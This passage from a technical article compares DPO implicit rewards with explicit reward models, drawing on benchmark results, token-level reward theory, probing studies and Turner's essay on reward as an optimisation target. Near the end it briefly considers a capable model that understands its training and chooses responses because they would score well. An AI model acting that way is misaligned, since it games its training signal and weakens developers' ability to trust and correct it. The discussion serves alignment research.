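Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) found the opposite in *RM-Bench*, where DPO models did better than their explicit counterparts. In most pairs, GPT-4o wrote both responses, and the rejected one contains an error, sometimes as small as one wrong word. Each response comes in three styles (short, detailed, and detailed with formatting), so a wrong answer can look more polished than the right one. On pairs where it does, a leading explicit reward model scored 46.6%, worse than guessing.

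Two of the four domains in this benchmark are maths and code, where implicit models trained on chat also did better in the experiments by Razin and colleagues. That may explain part of the disagreement. Another complication is that Liu and colleagues set the reference model's probability to 1 when they don't have the reference model, so the score becomes the policy's log-probability, which is the quantity that Chen and colleagues measured.

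Later benchmarks often test whether a model can pick the best of four responses, which lowers the score for guessing to 25%. Most prompts in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) are unpublished questions from real users. An explicit reward model with 8 billion parameters got the top score of 84.1%, ahead of much larger general models used as judges, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79.5%. Even the top model scored only 66.3% at recognising which response followed a precise instruction, such as avoiding the letter "u".

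One part of this benchmark also tests the size of the gaps between scores. For a question with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, the reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one. It also gets credit if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. The leading entries were explicit reward models and language-model judges, so the results provide little evidence about implicit rewards.

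*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models adapt to what a user asks for. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses in different styles and four prompts, each matched to a different response. For instance, a prompt asking for a legal definition of armed robbery calls for a short, formal answer, while a prompt about a workshop for teenagers calls for a chatty one. Each prompt also has two paraphrases.

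In the table, pairwise accuracy is how often the right response scores higher than one of the others, and best-of-four accuracy is how often it scores higher than all three.

| Model | Type of reward | Pairwise | Best of four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guessing | – | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Zephyr 7B | Implicit | 54.5% | 29.9% |
| Tulu 3 8B, DPO | Implicit | 55.4% | 31.1% |
| Tulu 3 8B, reward model | Explicit | 62.7% | 39.3% |
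| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B | Explicit | 68.0% | 46.6% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | Explicit | 70.0% | 49.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | Asked to rank all four | 69.8% | 49.3% |

A reward model that always ranked the four responses the same way, whatever the prompt, would score exactly 50% and 25%, because each response is the right one for one of the four prompts. The DPO models score only slightly higher. Zhou and Li also measure consistency, which is how often a prompt and its two paraphrases produce identical rankings. The DPO models were consistent 56% to 59% of the time, about as often as the best explicit models. But a model that ignored the prompt would be perfectly consistent, so consistency is only useful alongside accuracy. Qwen3 235B was accurate but gave consistent rankings only 16% of the time.

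The fairest comparison is between the two Tulu models, which share a backbone. The explicit one scores 7.3 points higher on pairs. Zhou and Li didn't train the models themselves, so the comparison doesn't control for preference data or training settings, which can matter a lot. For example, the Skywork model built on Llama 3.1 8B beats the explicit Tulu model by 5.3 points, even though their backbones are the same size and type. Size seems to matter less, at least across types, since the model with 235 billion parameters only matched one with 8 billion. All the responses came from language models, and the test is about style, so the results may not carry over to judging whether an answer is correct.

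### Does better ranking give better policies?

A reward model that scores higher on a benchmark can still produce a worse policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, those with higher scores on *RewardBench* tended to produce worse results in RLHF. Malik and colleagues report that scores on their newer benchmark correlate well with results when a reward model picks the best of several responses, but less well with results from PPO. In PPO, a high-scoring reward model could produce a much worse policy if the reward model and the policy came from different model families.

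The size of the reward gaps also matters for reinforcement learning, because a policy learns slowly when all its responses get similar rewards. After adjusting for scale, Razin and colleagues found larger gaps in explicit reward models than in implicit ones, for example 1.01 against 0.81 on new chat pairs. Smaller gaps might therefore be a second disadvantage of using an implicit reward for RLHF, besides its lower accuracy.

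Lin and colleagues tested the effect on policies directly with iterative DPO, in which a reward model labels new responses from the policy for another round of training. They started with a Gemma 2B model already trained with DPO, which had a length-corrected win rate of 10.1% against GPT-4. After two more rounds, the win rate was 13.9% with an explicit reward model as the labeller and 11.1% with the policy's own implicit reward. This was one small model on one benchmark, but it suggests that a separate reward model is worth training to label new responses, even when the policy is trained with DPO.

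## Does the implicit reward describe anything inside the model?

An implicit reward compares the trained policy with a reference model, so it can't be calculated from the policy alone. The optimal toy policy at β = 1 assigns probabilities of 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05 to A, B and C. In the table, that policy stays fixed while the reference model changes.

| Reference probabilities of A, B, C | Implicit rewards of A, B, C | Highest reward |
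| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 (the original) | −0.33, 0.67, −1.33 | B |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.08, 0.57, −1.84 | B |
| 0.20, 0.70, 0.10 | 0.59, −0.18, −0.64 | A |
| 0.36, 0.59, 0.05 (the policy itself) | 0, 0, 0 | none |

The reference model in the third row favours B even more than the policy does, so A gets the highest reward. The policy's weights and responses are the same in every row, so no single quantity inside the network can equal the implicit reward in all four.

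This doesn't rule out an internal reward. For the optimal policy, log π equals log π_ref + r/β − log Z. A network could compute the reference model's log-probability and the reward separately, then combine them. It could also store only the adjusted probabilities, without representing r anywhere. Both networks would assign the same probability to every response.

### Rewards for single tokens

The implicit reward of a response is a sum of log-ratios, one for each token. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, worked out what each term means. They treat the text so far as a state s and the next token as an action a, which leads to a new state s′. Let V*(s) be the highest value that the RLHF objective can reach from s onwards, with V* = 0 once the response ends. The optimal policy then satisfies

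β log [π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)] = r(s, a) + V*(s′) − V*(s)

The right-hand side is the token's optimal advantage, which is its own reward plus the change it makes to the expected value of the rest of the response.

In the earlier example, a right answer earns 2, and the reference model answers correctly 90% of the time after a careful opening and 10% of the time after a hasty one. If it chooses each opening half the time and β = 1, V* is 1.43 at the start, 1.91 after a careful opening and 0.49 after a hasty one.

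| Response | Log-ratio of opening | Log-ratio of answer | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful, right | 0.48 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| Careful, wrong | 0.48 | −1.91 | −1.43 |
| Hasty, right | −0.94 | 1.51 | 0.57 |
| Hasty, wrong | −0.94 | −0.49 | −1.43 |

A right answer gets an implicit reward of 0.09 after a careful opening and 1.51 after a hasty one, although raters value it at 2 in either case. The openings also get rewards, even though raters don't care about them. A correct step gets a reward close to zero if the reference model would almost certainly have written it too.

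Because of potential shaping, the table can't show which tokens the raters rewarded. If they had given an extra point for a careful opening and taken it back at the answer, every number in the table would be the same. Rafailov and colleagues prove that log-ratios can represent each class of token rewards that differ only by such shaping. The log-ratios are the member of their class for which V* is zero at every state, just as the implicit reward of a whole response is the member of its class for which Z equals 1.

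All this describes the optimal policy. The DPO loss depends only on each response's total implicit reward, so an imperfectly trained policy could get the totals right but divide them badly among the tokens.

### Do the token rewards pick out the right tokens?

Credit assignment means working out which parts of a response account for the judgement of the whole. Rafailov and colleagues tested it on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and introduced two errors, changing the salary to 250,000 and the entry-level position to a management one. The token rewards changed mainly at the two errors. This is encouraging, but they judged it by eye on a few examples.

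They also tested a consequence of the theory. If the policy is optimal, its most probable continuation is also the one with the best penalised reward. Beam search approximates the search for this continuation by keeping several unfinished responses at each step. With five beams, win rates rose by 10 to 15% over ordinary decoding. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and worse, which looks like over-optimisation of a flawed reward.

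Token rewards are also useful for judging unfinished responses. Adding the log-ratios up to some point cancels the intermediate values of V* and leaves the reward earned so far plus the change in V* since the start. In the example, a careful opening scores 0.48 and a hasty one −0.94 before either response reaches an answer. *TreeBoN* (2024) uses these partial sums from a DPO policy to guide a search through possible responses.

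The same idea gives process rewards, which score each step of a solution, without anyone labelling the steps. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on whether final answers are right and uses its log-ratios to reward the steps along the way. Such a score measures how promising a step is for the reference model, not whether it is valid, so a wrong step that usually leads to the right answer will score well.

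Written-out reasoning may give DPO more useful tokens to learn from. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization*, trained ten models to turn questions into database queries. DPO lowered accuracy for six of the models when the responses contained only the query, but improved all ten when the responses also contained reasoning steps. For Qwen2.5 7B, the gain from DPO was 0.2 points without reasoning and 4.5 points with it. Reasoning written by a much weaker model also helped. Liu and colleagues report that the implicit reward became better at separating correct responses from incorrect ones. Their result fits the token-level account, though longer responses could help for other reasons.

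Other results suggest that the token rewards are noisy. *Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026) reports that *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (Chen et al., 2025) found these rewards can give too much weight to punctuation and line breaks. Chen and colleagues train a separate model to supply token rewards.

Zhao and colleagues tracked token rewards while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO. They selected the 20% of tokens with the largest absolute rewards early in training and again late in training. The two groups shared 56% of their tokens, compared with the 20% expected by chance. The early rewards therefore carry some information, but the important tokens change a good deal. Between later checkpoints, rewards also fluctuated more where the reference model was less certain of the next token (rank correlation 0.86). A large log-ratio may therefore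 reflect an uncertain reference model rather than a strong preference.

Their method, Se-DPO, multiplies each token's log-ratio by a weight. A small network calculates this weight from the size of the token's reward and the reference model's uncertainty, and the weights average 1 within each response. With Llama 3 8B, Se-DPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 50.6%, compared with 40.8% for DPO. Calculating the weights once and then freezing them reduced the win rate to 41.2%.

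After correcting for length, the lead over DPO was still 9 points, but the score on MT-Bench, another chat test, fell from 8.2 to 6.9. The weights evidently affect training, sometimes for the better. Zhao and colleagues didn't compare them with human judgements of which tokens mattered, so the experiment doesn't show that the weights reflect the reasons for the raters' choices.

### Labelling new data with the implicit reward

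A DPO policy can generate new responses, rank them by its own implicit reward and train on the resulting pairs. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this over several rounds without using another model.

It isn't obvious what the policy could learn from its own labels. Suppose the new labels follow Bradley-Terry with the implicit reward as the score, β stays the same, and training is perfect. If the reference model also stays the same, the policy is already optimal for those labels and doesn't change. If the current policy becomes the new reference, the next policy is proportional to π²/π_ref. For the toy policy this gives (0.18, 0.81, 0.01), which is also what halving β would give. Self-labelling then weakens the KL penalty without adding information about the raters.

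In a real network, training on new responses can still help by spreading what the policy learned from some responses to others, though it can also spread mistakes. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues described earlier, self-labelling helped, but much less than labels from an explicit reward model.

*Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) raises a related concern about models that describe images. Some methods put more training weight on the words for which the model relies most on the image, but these words often describe things the model already sees well. If it recognises the men in a picture but overlooks the ships, training will concentrate on the men. Zhang and colleagues instead increase the weight on words the model seems to be guessing from the surrounding text.

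Implicit rewards can also be used to select from data that people have already labelled. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) keeps the 10% of pairs with the smallest gap in implicit reward between the chosen and rejected responses, which have the largest weight in the DPO gradient. Training on them matched or beat the full dataset in over two thirds of cases. The gap usually came from a different model than the one being trained, so it must reflect something about the pairs themselves. The method ranks pairs by the signed gap, so it first selects those where the implicit reward contradicts the label. This is a risk because some of those labels are probably wrong.

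### A reward from ordinary next-token training

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, claim that a language model contains a usable reward before any preference training. Their argument uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour on the assumption that the behaviour is close to optimal. One version looks for a Q-function, a score Q(s, a) for each token in each context that includes expected future reward. It chooses the Q-function that maximises the sum, over all tokens in the data, of

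Q(s, a) − α log Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/α)

where b runs over the vocabulary and α plays a role like that of β. Dividing by α gives the log-probability of token a under a softmax of Q/α. Maximising the sum is therefore the same as training a language model to predict the next token, and the model's logits (its token scores before the softmax) are a solution.

Li and colleagues then calculate each token's reward from the logits. Added up over a response, the rewards come to

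r(x, y) = α log π(y | x) + V(x)

where V(x) depends only on the prompt. The "endogenous reward", as they call it, therefore ranks responses to a prompt by how probable the model finds them. For responses of equal length, this is the same ranking as an implicit reward with a uniform reference model.

The algebra is correct, but the result can be called a reward only if the assumption about behaviour holds. If writers produce each text with probability proportional to exp(reward/α), more common texts have higher rewards. Otherwise, a popular misconception can get a higher reward than a fact that people seldom state. In the toy case, the reference model gives A the highest probability, although B is the best response. The rewards of single tokens are also partly arbitrary, because adding a constant to every logit at one position changes these rewards without changing any probability.

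*LC-ERD* (2026) repeats the proof and concludes that pretraining builds a reward for "the logical consistency of the data". But the proof does not refer to logic and would hold equally for a model trained on nonsense.

Even so, the endogenous reward of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct averaged 70.2% accuracy on RM-Bench, against 70.1% for the best explicit reward model in the comparison. The same Qwen model reached at most 64.6% when asked to judge the responses. However, Liu and colleagues list Qwen2.5 among the models that use DPO, so some of its accuracy may come from preference data rather than next-token training.

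The endogenous reward also depends heavily on instructions. Its accuracy on academic preferences was 77% with a system prompt about academic work, but 32% with one about literature and art. Li and colleagues see this as an advantage because users can adapt the reward without training. This dependence also means that the network has no single fixed ranking of responses for the method to read out.

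They then trained Qwen2.5-Math 7B on its own endogenous reward, and its average accuracy on five maths benchmarks rose from 33.0% to 38.8%. In theory, this training sharpens the model's distribution, because the best policy under a KL penalty of weight β is proportional to π^(1 + α/β). If α equals β, the probability of the most likely response in the toy case rises from 0.5 to 0.66.

Sharpening helps when the most probable answer tends to be right, and it had many errors to correct here because the base model often drifted into nonsense. Li and colleagues also prove that after this training, an upper bound on the policy's error grows linearly with response length instead of quadratically, though a smaller upper bound doesn't guarantee a better policy. They warn that the method could reinforce a model's existing biases and show that a second round would change nothing.

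### Looking inside the network

Everything so far concerns output probabilities. To look for a reward in the activations, researchers often train a probe, a small model that predicts some property from those activations.

Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, probed four small models with 70 million to 2 billion parameters. They used DPO to make some copies of each model more helpful and harmless, and others more toxic. For the five layers that training changed most, they used sparse autoencoders to break activations into a limited number of active features. A probe using these features could distinguish text the training favoured from text it discouraged with at least 99.8% accuracy.

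A language model can presumably tell toxic text from polite text before DPO. The study doesn't compare the networks with the same networks before training, so it doesn't show that DPO created the difference.

A harder test used PPO with a reward that adds up ratings of individual words, from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive), and the probes had to predict those ratings. They got the sign right for 76% to 92% of words, but the rank correlation with the ratings was only 0.02 to 0.09 and was statistically significant for one of the three models. For example, one probe predicted −0.81 for "precious", which is rated 2.7. The networks clearly distinguish positive words from negative ones, but these results are poor evidence that they represent the size of the reward.

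Marks and colleagues also removed features that GPT-4 had judged relevant to the task. The average reward fell from 1.95 to 1.69 in one model, from 2.07 to 1.96 in another, and not at all in the third. This is the right kind of test because it changes the network instead of only observing it. However, the effects are modest, and removing features can damage a model's writing overall. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that they don't explain how the features affect the feedback signal.

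*Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) reports that classifiers trained on the hidden states of ordinary models such as OLMo, Llama and Mistral also perform well, and concludes that these states encode reward signals. An explicit reward model works for much the same reason, since it computes a score from a language model's hidden vector. Such results show that information about quality is available in the network, but not that this information affects which words the network produces.

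In experiments by Razin and colleagues, explicit reward models handled reworded answers well, but implicit ones built from the same language models didn't. This suggests that an implicit reward can miss a distinction that the model's hidden vectors could support. Preference training hadn't connected that distinction to the probabilities of the new words.

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that DPO reduced toxic output in GPT-2 medium without removing the parts of the network that promote it. The trained model bypassed those parts, and a simple intervention could bring the toxic behaviour back. A bypass like this lowers the DPO loss without any estimate of how good a response is. But the study covers one behaviour in a small model, and training a large model on varied preferences might produce a more general mechanism.

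### Does training on a reward make a model pursue it?

In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues that we shouldn't expect reinforcement learning to produce a system that aims at reward. Reward is a number in the update rule that determines which computations training strengthens. For instance, a robot rewarded for collecting litter might develop circuits that detect litter and steer towards it, but none that represent the reward.

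The argument seems even stronger for DPO. The policy generates no responses during training, so there are none of its own to score. The implicit reward appears only in the loss, after the policy and the reference model have calculated their probabilities.

Turner gives reasons why a model need not represent reward, but there are also good reasons to think it might. Preference data cover poems, code, refusals and much else, and a model could fit them more simply with a general estimate of what raters like than with thousands of separate habits. Swamy and colleagues' evidence that judging can be easier to learn than writing gives this some support. Pretraining data also include many reviews, marks and arguments about quality, so the model may already have such an estimate, and DPO might only need to connect it to the output.

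A more worrying possibility is that a capable model understands how its developers train it and chooses responses because they would score well. Training would reinforce this whenever the responses did score well. Some systems search for reward explicitly, such as a program that uses partial sums of implicit rewards to choose between continuations. In that case the search program optimizes for reward, but the network inside it may not.

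Also, a model can represent reward without pursuing it, just as a film critic can predict which films will win prizes without wanting to make one. Even a probe that read quality perfectly would therefore show only that the model represents quality.

### What would count as evidence?

To support the claim that DPO creates an internal reward, a probe should predict raters' choices across new topics, wordings and languages, and predict them better from the trained policy's activations than from the reference model's. Without that comparison, the probe's accuracy may only reflect what the model learned in pretraining.

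More specifically, the token-level theory suggests that if a network evaluates responses as it writes them, its activations should track V* before the answer appears. In the example, V* is 1.91 after a careful opening and 0.49 after a hasty one. A network that had only learned to prefer careful openings wouldn't need to compute V*.

The most convincing evidence would come from changing the supposed reward and observing how the output changes. In the toy case at β = 1, the formula for the optimal policy predicts how the output should change.

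| Change to the internal reward | Predicted probabilities of A, B, C |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.36, 0.59, 0.05 |
| Set to zero | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 |
| Doubled | 0.18, 0.81, 0.01 |
| Reversed | 0.43, 0.10, 0.47 |

If the model represents the implicit reward internally, setting that representation to zero should restore the reference model, and reversing it should make the worst response the most likely. These interventions would have to work on poems, code and refusals. If they changed only the amount of toxic language, the supposed reward would be a control for toxicity.
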